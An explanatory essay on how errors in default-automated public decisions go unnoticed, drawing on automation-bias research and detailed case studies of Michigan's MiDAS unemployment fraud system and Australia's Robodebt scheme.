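# Who catches the unusual case when decisions are automated by default

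## How a wrong decision goes unnoticed when the machine decides by default

A decision is automated by default when the machine's output takes effect unless someone acts to stop or change it. Public agencies have let computers refuse benefits, calculate debts and accuse people of fraud this way. Most cases are ordinary and fit the rule, but edge cases differ in a way that should change the decision and that the rule or model does not take into account. For example, a rule may assume steady wages when a fruit picker earns a year's income in three months. The computer processes the picker's file like any other, and the wrong answer looks the same as a right one. Three scandals brought the problem to public attention: Michigan's unemployment fraud system (2013 to 2017), the Robodebt scheme in Australia (2015 to 2020) and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (2005 to 2021).

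When a caseworker decides every case, someone has to open the fruit picker's file before a decision is made. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, explains that such officials must treat everyone alike by following set rules, but must also use discretion to respond to individual circumstances. Discretion also lets their prejudices and moods affect decisions, and Green cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately and consistently than public servants do. But a caseworker with discretion can at least stop at an odd file, while an algorithm applies its rules to a novel or marginal case without adapting them.

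When decisions are automated by default, the decision comes first, and a person looks at the file only if something prompts them to. Noticing the picker's seasonal earnings is part of a caseworker's job, but when the automated decision takes effect without review, it may be nobody's job, and in practice the picker often has to do it.

Agencies commonly respond by keeping a human in the loop, meaning a person who must or can act before an automated decision takes effect. If a caseworker only has the option to step in, every decision takes effect when she is absent, whereas a required signature would hold them up. Even a required signature can become a formality. Green warns that laws restricting "solely" automated decisions give agencies a reason to add a person who rubber-stamps the output.

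### Where someone can catch the error

A wrong decision can come to light at several points, roughly in this order:

- The rule may contain an exception that covers the case. Its designers had to foresee the case in order to write one, so an edge case gets past this point by definition.
- The machine may flag the case and pass it to a person with the authority to decide it, which is escalation. This works only if the data hold some sign that the case is unusual. A miss lets an edge case through as routine, and a false alarm sends a routine case to a person.
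- A member of staff may look at the output and change it. That change is an override.
- The person affected may contest the decision through a complaint, an internal review, a tribunal or a court.
- An auditor or a court may examine the system as a whole, often after it has been running for years.

Contesting a decision is hardest for people with the fewest resources. Green points out that a right to human review after a decision leaves people to request that review themselves, once they have already been harmed. Many lack the knowledge or means to do so, and for those who do ask, a remedy may come too late to prevent the harm.

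Correcting one case also falls short of error discovery, which happens when the organisation, and not only the person affected, learns that a kind of decision is wrong. A tribunal can restore the fruit picker's benefit, and the same rule can refuse another picker the next day. Unless someone connects the two cases, the agency won't learn that the rule is wrong.

### What the usual rates measure

To know its true error rate, an agency would have to carefully decide a sample of cases again without relying on the machine's answers. It usually already has other figures that are easier to collect.

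The override rate is the share of the machine's decisions that staff change. Write *e* for the share of decisions that are wrong, *d* for the chance that staff change a wrong one and *f* for the chance that they change a right one. Then

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

A low override rate can mean either that the machine is accurate or that its reviewers are inattentive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff override 0.5 per cent of the machine's decisions and never overturn a correct one, so *f* is zero. The machine could be wrong in 0.5 per cent of cases, with staff catching every error, or in 10 per cent of cases, with staff catching one error in twenty. A high override rate is also ambiguous, because staff may be changing decisions that were right.

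The appeal rate is the share of decisions that the people affected challenge. It depends on the number of errors, but also on how clear the decision letter is, how much money is at stake, how long people have to appeal and how persistent they are. An agency can lower its appeal rate by making better decisions or by making appeals harder, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which happened.

The reversal rate is the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change, and it means little unless we know which decisions they reviewed. People appeal the decisions they think are wrong and worth contesting, so a reversal rate of 40 per cent on appeal does not mean that 40 per cent of all decisions are wrong. A rate of 5 per cent also does not show that the people who did not appeal had no grounds for complaint.

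### A hundred thousand invented decisions

The numbers in this example are invented. An agency's system makes 100,000 decisions in a year and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, which is 2,000 decisions. Of the people who receive a wrong decision, 7 per cent appeal, or 140 people. Suppose the reviewers reverse every wrong decision they see and uphold every right one. The agency sees 140 reversals among 100,000 decisions, an apparent error rate of 0.14 per cent. The true rate is more than fourteen times as high, and 1,860 wrong decisions stand.

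Some people appeal correct decisions too. The table shows the same year twice, once with 1 per cent of people who received correct decisions appealing and once with 0.1 per cent.

| Invented figures | 1% of correct decisions appealed | 0.1% of correct decisions appealed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 140 | 140 |
| Appeals against correct decisions | 980 | 98 |
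| Appeal rate | 1.12% | 0.24% |
| Reversal rate among appeals | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| Reversals as a share of all decisions | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| True error rate | 2% | 2% |

The same machine makes the same errors in both columns, but reviewers uphold seven in eight appealed decisions in one and overturn most of what they see in the other. A manager could report the first result to a parliamentary committee, and a journalist could use the second to call the system broken.

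The apparent error rate is the true error rate multiplied by the share of wrong decisions that people appeal and the share of those appeals that succeed. Here that is 0.02 × 0.07 × 1, or 0.14 per cent. The agency sees only this product. It cannot work out the true rate because it does not know that 7 per cent of wrong decisions are appealed. To measure that share, it would have to count the wrong decisions that nobody appealed. If switching to a more confusing letter halved the appeals, the apparent error rate would drop to 0.07 per cent and the system would seem to have improved.

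Someone who read the 140 reversals together could still notice the problem. But they are spread over twenty offices, seven a year in each, and a reviewer who sees one every seven or eight weeks has little reason to suspect a pattern.

### What researchers knew before 2013

The example leaves out staff review, which might stop some of the 2,000 errors before anyone has to appeal. By 2013, when Michigan's system began, thirty years of research had given reasons to doubt that staff would catch most such errors. Most of that evidence came from cockpits, control rooms and visual search tasks, which are very different from work in benefits offices.

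Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants in which a computer handles normal running and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. This includes watching the computer, which people do badly. Vigilance research going back to 1950 had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators stop checking equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not help much, since people can copy down figures without taking them in.

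Bainbridge also objected that an organisation brings in the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether the computer is doing the job well. If human judgement was too weak to make the decision, it is unclear on what grounds a human should overrule the computer's. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The objection applies to paperwork as much as to chemical plants. A benefits reviewer does have advantages over a plant operator, since she can ring the claimant or ask for a payslip, but her skill is more fragile. Former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of the early 1980s, and Bainbridge reported a concern that later generations would never acquire the same knowledge, because it comes only from doing the work.

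In an experiment by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), reported in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, 24 adults tracked a target and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulation while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected faults. The participants knew that the computer would miss some faults and that they were responsible for catching those. For some participants, the computer's reliability stayed fixed at either 87.5 or 56.25 per cent, while for others it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. Those whose computer varied were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed. The others caught far fewer, with no significant difference between the high and low reliability levels. This is worrying for benefits systems, because a fixed rule behaves the same way every day. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the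 research, concludes that this complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as they do for a caseworker with her own queue.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of output, without checking enough. It can cause errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which they follow the machine when it is wrong. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied both with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulator through 100 events that called for a response. Half had only their instruments. The other half also had an automated aid that prompted them, and they knew that the aid could fail but the instruments were always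 right.

The aid gave no prompt for six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these (about 41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). On six other events the aid gave a wrong prompt. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these prompts, although accurate instruments were on the same screen, and only one student followed none of them. Students relied on the aid even though they underrated it, guessing that it caught about 81 per cent of events when it caught 94 per cent, so blind faith does not explain their errors well.

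Yet students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. The whole gain came from the 88 events on which the aid was right. Someone who tracked only total accuracy would have called the aid a success, with some justification, but would have missed that the remaining errors were concentrated in the events on which it failed.

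Skitka's team then tested several remedies on 144 students. Neither kind of error fell when the team added a second crew member, told students they must verify each prompt, or displayed the word "Verify" beside it. Teaching students about the two kinds of error cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omissions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) also reports experiments on a simulated medical task in which a warning reduced the bias non-experts picked up from an AI system. No one has found that expertise reliably prevents these errors. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots in one simulator trial shut down an engine after a false fire message, then said on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

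Reviewers are more likely to miss a wrong decision when wrong decisions are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search displays somewhat like airport baggage scans. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that the searchers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only one display in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff's own experiment had similar results, with misses rising from 10 to 31 per cent as targets became rare. False alarms were almost absent, at 0.06 per cent. After long runs of empty displays, people had learned to answer "nothing there" quickly.

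Fleck and Mitroff also gave half of their 20 participants a key to correct the previous answer, and misses of rare targets in that group fell to 10 per cent. Many of the misses had been slips of the hand by people who had seen the target. That is a good reason to let a reviewer go back to a file she has just approved. It may not help with an edge case, because there is no familiar outline for her to recognise just after approving it. The participants also answered in under three seconds, far faster than anyone reads a file, and Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the low-prevalence effect applied to radiologists, who take their time. But Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite later studies that found it in trained radiologists and in American airport screeners.

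Edge cases also come in many kinds, each rarer than edge cases as a whole. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from an airport-screening game in which players spotted 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. If the 2,000 errors in the invented example were split equally among twenty kinds, each kind would make up 0.1 per cent of the files.

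Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare things. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the effect to wandering attention. Neither forcing people to wait before answering nor filming them as they search has removed the effect. Becker and colleagues had more success by mixing in extra displays with known targets and telling people afterwards whether they had found them. This mainly helped people find targets that looked like the planted ones. An agency could plant known errors in its reviewers' queue, but only errors of a kind it had already discovered.

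## Michigan's unemployment fraud system, 2013 to 2017

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could accuse a claimant of fraud, set the penalty and start collecting the money without an employee opening the file. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, traces the system to the state's financial problems after 2008. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state auditor had found that it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had gone more than three years without collecting fraud penalties. Between October 2013 and August 2015 the agency made nearly 68,000 fraud findings, about 44,000 of which it later reversed.

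### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

*Unemployed and Under Attack* (Northern Express, 2016) describes the case of Theresa Martin of Kewadin, who drew unemployment benefits while working part-time in 2013. She had to report her earnings weekly, but her employer paid her every two weeks, so she split each payment evenly between the two weeks. Her employer had given the state her actual earnings for each week. If she earned, say, $100 one week and $300 the next, she would have reported $200 for each. The total would be correct, but each week would be off by $100. A caseworker comparing the two records would have had a good chance of seeing why.

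MiDAS detected only that the weeks did not match. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), set out the steps that followed such a mismatch:

1. MiDAS flagged the file and issued a multiple-choice questionnaire, either to the claimant's online account or by post.
2. The claimant had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. If no answer came, the result was a finding that she had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency.
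3. If she did answer, MiDAS applied "logic trees", which were fixed rules supplied by the agency. Certain answers led to a finding of fraud even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information.
4. MiDAS sent two notices and a list of overpayments. The list demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount, depending on whether the overpayment reached $500.
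5. If she did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded the benefits, the penalty and interest. It then intercepted her state and federal tax refunds, and if those did not cover the debt, the agency garnished her wages.

The penalty was for intentional fraud, but the court noted that MiDAS was not programmed to determine whether anyone had meant to mislead the agency. The rule treated a failure to reply as proof of intent. The agency's older questionnaire had warned people that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding, and had given the facts behind the suspicion. The new one omitted both, against the advice of CSG, a consulting firm the state had hired. The two notices had the same title and form number but different contents, and neither explained why the agency thought the claimant had acted intentionally.

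Many claimants had stopped checking their online accounts once their benefits ended. Martin's lawyer, Mark Risk, cross-examined a caseworker and asked why the agency posted accusations to those accounts but sent the later bills by mail. She answered that people weren't looking at their accounts. An agency spokeswoman defended the practice, saying the agency encouraged people to keep checking for up to six years.

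Martin had collected about $2,000 in benefits, and the state billed her almost $9,000. She paid part of it out of fear, and the state took her income tax refund. A year and a half after the bill arrived, her case reached a judge, who dismissed it almost immediately. She then had to ring the agency day after day to get back $5,200. The agency had penalised her for averaging her pay over two weeks, but it was averaging other claimants' wages over a whole quarter to find fraud. Australia's Robodebt scheme later similarly averaged income over a year.

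CSG had suggested that an examiner review each decision MiDAS proposed and get a manager's approval to disagree. Overriding MiDAS would therefore have taken more work than agreeing with it. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the consequences seemed too harsh. That hesitation may have let some fraud through, but it also gave staff a reason to check a file like Martin's more carefully.

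### The cases that nobody appealed

Under pressure from Congress and the federal government, Michigan decided its unappealed fraud cases again. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Fraud cases, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Share reversed in the review | Approximate number reversed |
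|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, no appeal | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator, no appeal | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All cases without an appeal | 62,784 | 70% | 43,900 |
| Resolved on appeal | 4,955 | outside the review | |

The first two rows do not add up exactly to the third because the agency rounded its percentages. The precise total was 43,928, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

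Appeals resolved 4,955 of the 67,739 cases, or 7.3 per cent. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about one in ten of the wrong findings. The other 43,928 wrong findings stood until the agency reopened the files.

Those who did appeal usually won. In February 2016 the state auditor reported that judges had affirmed the agency's finding in only 8 per cent of misrepresentation appeals. According to the Associated Press (2017), 64 per cent ended in dismissal, and judges sent another 22 per cent back to the agency to reconsider. Among the cases that nobody appealed, the agency upheld 30 per cent of its own findings. The people who appealed may have had somewhat stronger cases, but most of those who did not appeal also had good grounds.

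Some people never learned that they had been accused, or learned only after the 30 days to appeal had passed. The notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. Auditors found that the agency had failed to answer nearly 235,000 phone calls, 89.1 per cent of the total, in two sample weeks of 2014, Bridge Michigan reported in January 2017. The agency objected that this counted repeated attempts by the same callers, but by its own count of unique calls it still missed 48 per cent.

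The gap between 85 and 44 per cent may not be entirely due to human investigators, because the agency did not refer cases to them at random and the two groups may have differed from the start. For instance, cases in which the claimant or employer had supplied more information might have been more likely to reach an investigator and also easier to uphold later.

Staff involvement did not always mean that someone had exercised judgement. The federal court found that staff applied the same logic trees as MiDAS, so an unanswered questionnaire led to a fraud finding whether a person or the system closed the file. In the case of Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs, the agency's witness testified that an examiner had made the findings. But the log had the word "batch", which marked an automatic step, beside each change from pending to closed. The changes came seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and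 1 a.m.

Investigators also worked under the same policies. Averaging a quarter's wages, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed, accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report on cases with staff involvement. An investigator who followed the agency's rules would have repeated that error. More than four in ten of the findings in the investigators' group were reversed on review. Investigators may still have prevented many wrong findings, but the figures don't show how many.

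### What a reversal meant

The state pointed out that a reversal did not always mean the claimant had been entitled to the money. It said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they should not have had but had not intended to commit fraud. This is a fair correction to the claim that 44,000 people owed nothing. The cases also involved fewer than 44,000 people, because some people had more than one case.

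The interim report makes the state's point harder to assess. The agency reversed original findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often did not do. Without the breakdown, the agency lacked the evidence to prove fraud, but the reversal did not establish whether the claimant had been overpaid. In another 5 per cent of reversals, the agency concluded that there had been no overpayment.

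The finding of fraud also accounted for four-fifths of the debt before interest, because the penalty was four times the overpayment. Michigan demanded $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties from Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal case. Even if she had owed the full $7,095, removing the finding of fraud would have cancelled the penalties.

Many people had not yet paid anything when the agency cleared them. In the interim report, refunds were due in only 13 per cent of the reversed cases. The full review led to refunds of $20.8 million.

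### Where the 93 per cent comes from

The error rate most often cited for MiDAS, 93 per cent, comes from the first part of the state's review. By the end of 2016 the agency had re-examined 22,427 cases, upholding 1,462 findings of fraud and overturning 20,965. An Associated Press (2017) report describes these as cases the computer had handled alone.

The 85 per cent figure covers the larger group of 40,195 cases. If the first batch all belonged to that group, the remaining 17,768 cases included about 13,200 reversals, a rate of roughly 74 per cent. So either the first batch contained weaker fraud findings than the rest, or the reviewers became less willing to overturn findings. The agency may also have moved some cases into the computer-only group, since it reported about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement in May 2017 but 22,589 in August.

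The lower figure, 85 per cent, is the better estimate for findings that the computer made alone and nobody appealed, because it covers all of them. Neither figure covers every case MiDAS handled. *Automated Stategraft*, by the law professor Rachael Kohl, applies the 93 per cent to more than 60,000 findings, but the full review reversed 70 per cent of the unappealed cases. The 85 per cent is also not the share of all claims that MiDAS got wrong, since it counts only people the agency had accused of fraud. The review did not look for fraud the system had missed.

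### How the error came to light

Lawyers and advocates for the unemployed saw the pattern across many hearings. Deb Fragel, an advocate, told FOX 17 (*State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed*, 2016) that people took time off work and travelled to hearings where their cases were then dropped. Judges saw the pattern too, but each ruling settled only the case in front of them. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recorded the plaintiffs' allegation that officials had removed some judges from fraud cases after the judges raised concerns. The court did not decide at that stage whether this was true.

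Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice was not followed. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2021), could not establish which director had received it. The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, 22 months after the launch. Its director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, said she ordered this because staff had told her that the system was finding fraud too often. Kohl cites a different but compatible account from the vendor, which said the state asked for the change only after newspapers had made MiDAS a big enough issue.

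Turning the system off did not correct the findings it had already made. The Department of Labor warned Moffett-Massey in September 2015 that an automated system was not allowed to make fraud determinations, but she disputed its reading of the rules. In November the department formally found that the practice had violated federal regulations. The auditor's count of failed appeals followed three months later.

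Michigan Public's *State review* reports that the fund holding penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. This growth might have been another warning, but a manager who believed that MiDAS was catching cheats would have seen it as a success.

Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, took up the cases in the spring of 2016 and demanded a review of every fraud finding since the system was automated. He credited FOX 17's reporters with helping to uncover the problem. The governor's office replied that state law barred it from reopening cases more than a year old. According to Michigan Public's *Rep. Levin* (2016), the Department of Labor had told Levin that this limit did not apply where the state had broken federal rules. The state also risked losing as much as $100 million in federal money, according to WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen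 Unemployment Fraud Cases*.

Levin published the 93 per cent result in December 2016. In January the state reassigned Moffett-Massey and said it would review the remaining cases. It finished the review in August 2017, three years and ten months after the launch and two years after turning off the automatic decisions. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported that by then the state had also dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

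The agency said trained staff had made every fraud decision since August 2015. John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, which represented many of the accused, doubted this. He described dozens of hearings at which the employee who had approved the accusation told the judge there was no basis for it. The agency accused Blanche Jackson of Detroit in 2016. She won her appeal but still received a bill for $4,000.

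### The courts and the settlement

In February 2017, *Zynda v. Arwood* became the first federal suit to settle. The agency agreed that from then on it would send fraud findings by post as well as email and delay collection while an appeal was pending (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). Michigan also passed a law against basing fraud findings solely on discrepancies identified by a computer, and cut the maximum penalty from 400 to 100 per cent.

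Compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman protested on time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund anyway in June 2015. He sued on 9 September. Three weeks later the agency declared its finding void, and it returned his money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people could claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process, which includes fair notice and a hearing. That October the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024.

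MiDAS had accused about 40,000 people, and most of them got nothing from the settlement. In 2019 the same court had ruled that the six-month limit for claimants to act ran from the first seizure of their property, so the settlement covered only people whose first loss came on or after 9 March 2015, six months before Bauserman sued. Lawyers received 9,989 submissions through a website for possible claimants, and WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reports that just over 3,000 people would receive money.

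Cahoo's suit against individual managers failed when a federal appeals court granted immunity to Geskey and Moffett-Massey in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The four remaining plaintiffs had been sent questionnaires and notices and could have appealed at several levels before the state took any money. No earlier case had clearly established that this process was inadequate. The court left open whether the notices met constitutional standards. It treated the right to appeal as a real protection, which is reasonable given the procedure as written, but appeals had resolved only about one MiDAS fraud case in fourteen.

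Kohl wrote in 2024 that the agency was still garnishing the wages of some people who had missed the 30-day deadline, because it regarded the findings against them as final.

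## Robodebt in Australia, 2015 to 2020

Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's wages over as much as a year to find overpaid benefits, whereas Michigan averaged them over a quarter to find fraud. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the earnings people had reported to it with those their employers had reported to the tax office, and billed people for overpayments it inferred from the difference. The government gave up the method in November 2019. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts, according to the investigating Royal Commission's overview, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

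### How an average became a debt

Australian law bases these benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that someone who earns nothing for a while gets help during that time. The tax office had only a total from each employer, usually for the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how the scheme turned that total into a debt:

1. It took the person's pay for the year from tax office records.
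2. It spread the pay evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.
3. It compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. Where the average was higher, it invited the person to show that they had not under-reported.
5. If they could not show this, the department demanded back the benefits they would not have received on the averaged income.

This example uses invented figures and a simplified benefit. A person with no income receives $500 a fortnight. The first $100 of fortnightly earnings doesn't affect the benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. A fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. For the next 13 fortnights she has no work, correctly reports zero earnings and receives $500 each time.

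Her pay for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. On that income her benefit would have been 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100), or $50 a fortnight. Although she owes nothing, the scheme therefore treats $450 of each payment as an overpayment. Over 13 fortnights this comes to $5,850, and a 10 per cent penalty brings the bill to $6,435.

If a cleaner earns $1,000 every fortnight and claims benefits all year, but reports only $600 a fortnight, he receives $250 a fortnight when he should receive $50. Averaging correctly identifies the overpayment because his average fortnightly earnings are the same as his actual earnings.

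| Invented figures | Fruit picker | Cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the year | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Real pay per fortnight while on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reported pay per fortnight | $0 | $600 |
| Averaged pay per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Debt by averaging, before penalty | $5,850 | $5,200 |
| Real overpayment | $0 | $5,200 |

The picker reported honestly but got the larger bill. Accurate employment dates would have prevented this, because the system averaged pay over the period the employer gave. But employers were allowed to give the whole financial year, and often did so for people who had worked only part of it. Even accurate dates would not have helped someone whose hours changed from week to week within one job.

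Edge cases are rare in most automated systems, but under Robodebt people with steady work were the exception. Terry Carney, a law professor who heard Robodebt cases as a tribunal member, said in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) that the department's data showed stable fortnightly earnings for only 7 per cent of its clients. Peter Whiteford, who prepared an expert report for the Royal Commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to be misjudged because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

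In 2014, before the scheme began, Human Services found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts calculated manually, according to a government summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Human Services therefore knew that averaging rarely gave the right amount. Some of the differences may have been small or in the person's favour, so the figure does not mean that 95 per cent of people owed nothing.

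### What staff had done before

Before Robodebt, Human Services already matched benefit records against tax records. Each year it picked out about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the person to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. Staff seldom averaged income, and when they did, they usually had the person's agreement and other evidence that the result was reliable. An officer following this procedure would have had a good chance of clearing the fruit picker with one phone call.

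Under Robodebt, Human Services stopped making these inquiries and left them to the person affected. It treated the tax office figure as sufficient unless the person disproved it. The scheme reached back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for only six months. Some employers had since gone out of business, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. Staff who designed the letters left out the compliance division's phone number to make people reply online.

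Replying could also lead to a debt. The letter asked people to confirm their employer's name and their earnings for the period. Many confirmed a correct yearly total without being warned that the department would average it.

The savings depended on leaving staff out of the process. The government expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this scheme, and planned to act on 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years. Tasmanian Times reproduces the Royal Commission's criticism that a discrepancy is not necessarily an overpayment, and that the files officers had already reviewed had probably yielded most of the money. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files it had previously reviewed in a year.

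### The versions of the scheme

After small pilots, a manual version of Robodebt began in July 2015. Staff handled the cases but relied on the tax office data if a person did not respond, and the department's use of averaging rose sharply. The online version, called the Online Compliance Intervention, had a limited release in July 2016 and went into full operation that September.

In early 2017, after weeks of bad publicity, the department renamed the scheme Employment Income Confirmation. It paused the use of averaged data in some unfinished reviews until August, and the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, required a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. Another version, CUPI, followed in October 2018. By then the department had largely stopped expecting people to do everything online and was hiring temporary workers to deal with them by phone.

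Most reviews took place after the government had restored this staff work. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews for the online version, 681,292 for its 2017 successor and 247,459 for CUPI, so about 81 per cent of these 1.15 million reviews came after the change. Staff could do little about the main error, because the policy still allowed them to average a person's pay when no better information had arrived. Michigan's investigators had been in much the same position when they applied their agency's own wage averaging. The Royal Commission accepted that Tudge wanted to make the system easier to use, but found that he had left both averaging and the reversed burden of proof in place.

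### How few people contested their debts

A person who disputed a debt could ask the department for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. Bill Shorten, the minister for government services when the Royal Commission reported, counts 19,780 internal reviews and 4,339 tribunal reviews related to Robodebt in *Don’t feel sorry for politicians & bureaucrats who facilitated unlawful robodebt scheme*. Carney puts the number of unlawful debts at 794,000, held by about 526,000 people. That is roughly 2.5 internal reviews and 0.5 tribunal reviews for every 100 debts. These rates are approximate, since one review could cover several debts and not every review was about averaging. In Michigan, appeals had resolved about 7 per cent of fraud cases.

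Carney says the tribunal dealt with a much smaller share of the debts, only 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. That is close to the number of tribunal decisions against averaging divided by the number of debts, so it probably leaves out thousands of reviews that people withdrew or that were decided on other grounds.

The department wrote to old addresses and to online accounts that people no longer checked, and some first heard of a debt from a debt collector. Even those who knew about a debt found it difficult to contest, because the notices did not explain the calculation and people could not easily see that it was based on an average. Complaining publicly was also risky. The Royal Commission found that Tudge had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

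### The tribunal decisions

From 2016, tribunal members began setting aside debts because averaging did not show what a person had actually earned. On 8 March 2017 Carney went further and ruled that averaging was unlawful, because it gave too little evidence to establish a debt. He also held that benefit recipients did not have to produce payslips to avoid owing the money. He made four more such rulings that year. In September he learned that the tribunal would not renew his appointment, which ended almost 40 years of service. The Royal Commission said it did not have enough evidence to infer that the decision not to renew was an attempt to prevent scrutiny.

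Sources disagree about how many tribunal decisions rejected averaging. Shorten told parliament that the Royal Commission had found 424, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The Canberra Times gives 431 from the same report, along with 114 that accepted averaging in the circumstances. The Royal Commission issued a corrected edition four days after the first, which may explain the difference. On either count, the tribunal rejected averaging in 79 per cent of the decisions that took a position on it.

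Carney, however, has spoken of 220 rulings. No one seems to have published a reconciliation of the two counts, but they are described differently. The Royal Commission counted decisions in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because the department had averaged income. Carney described his 220 as findings of illegality. A tribunal member could reject an averaged figure as weak evidence without holding that the practice was unlawful, so Carney's 220 may be a subset of the Royal Commission's count. The 114 decisions in the department's favour also support its position less than they seem to, because the Royal Commission found that the tribunal had not considered the relevant provisions of the law in those cases.

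When Human Services lost at the tribunal, it obtained other evidence and recalculated that person's debt as ordered, but it kept averaging other people's income. It could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, but it appealed none of the decisions against averaging. *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that Carney told the Royal Commission the department normally "rapidly appealed" decisions that threatened a major policy. The tribunal heard first-tier cases in private and did not publish the decisions, so a person with an identical debt had no way to find out that others had won. An appeal would have made the arguments public.

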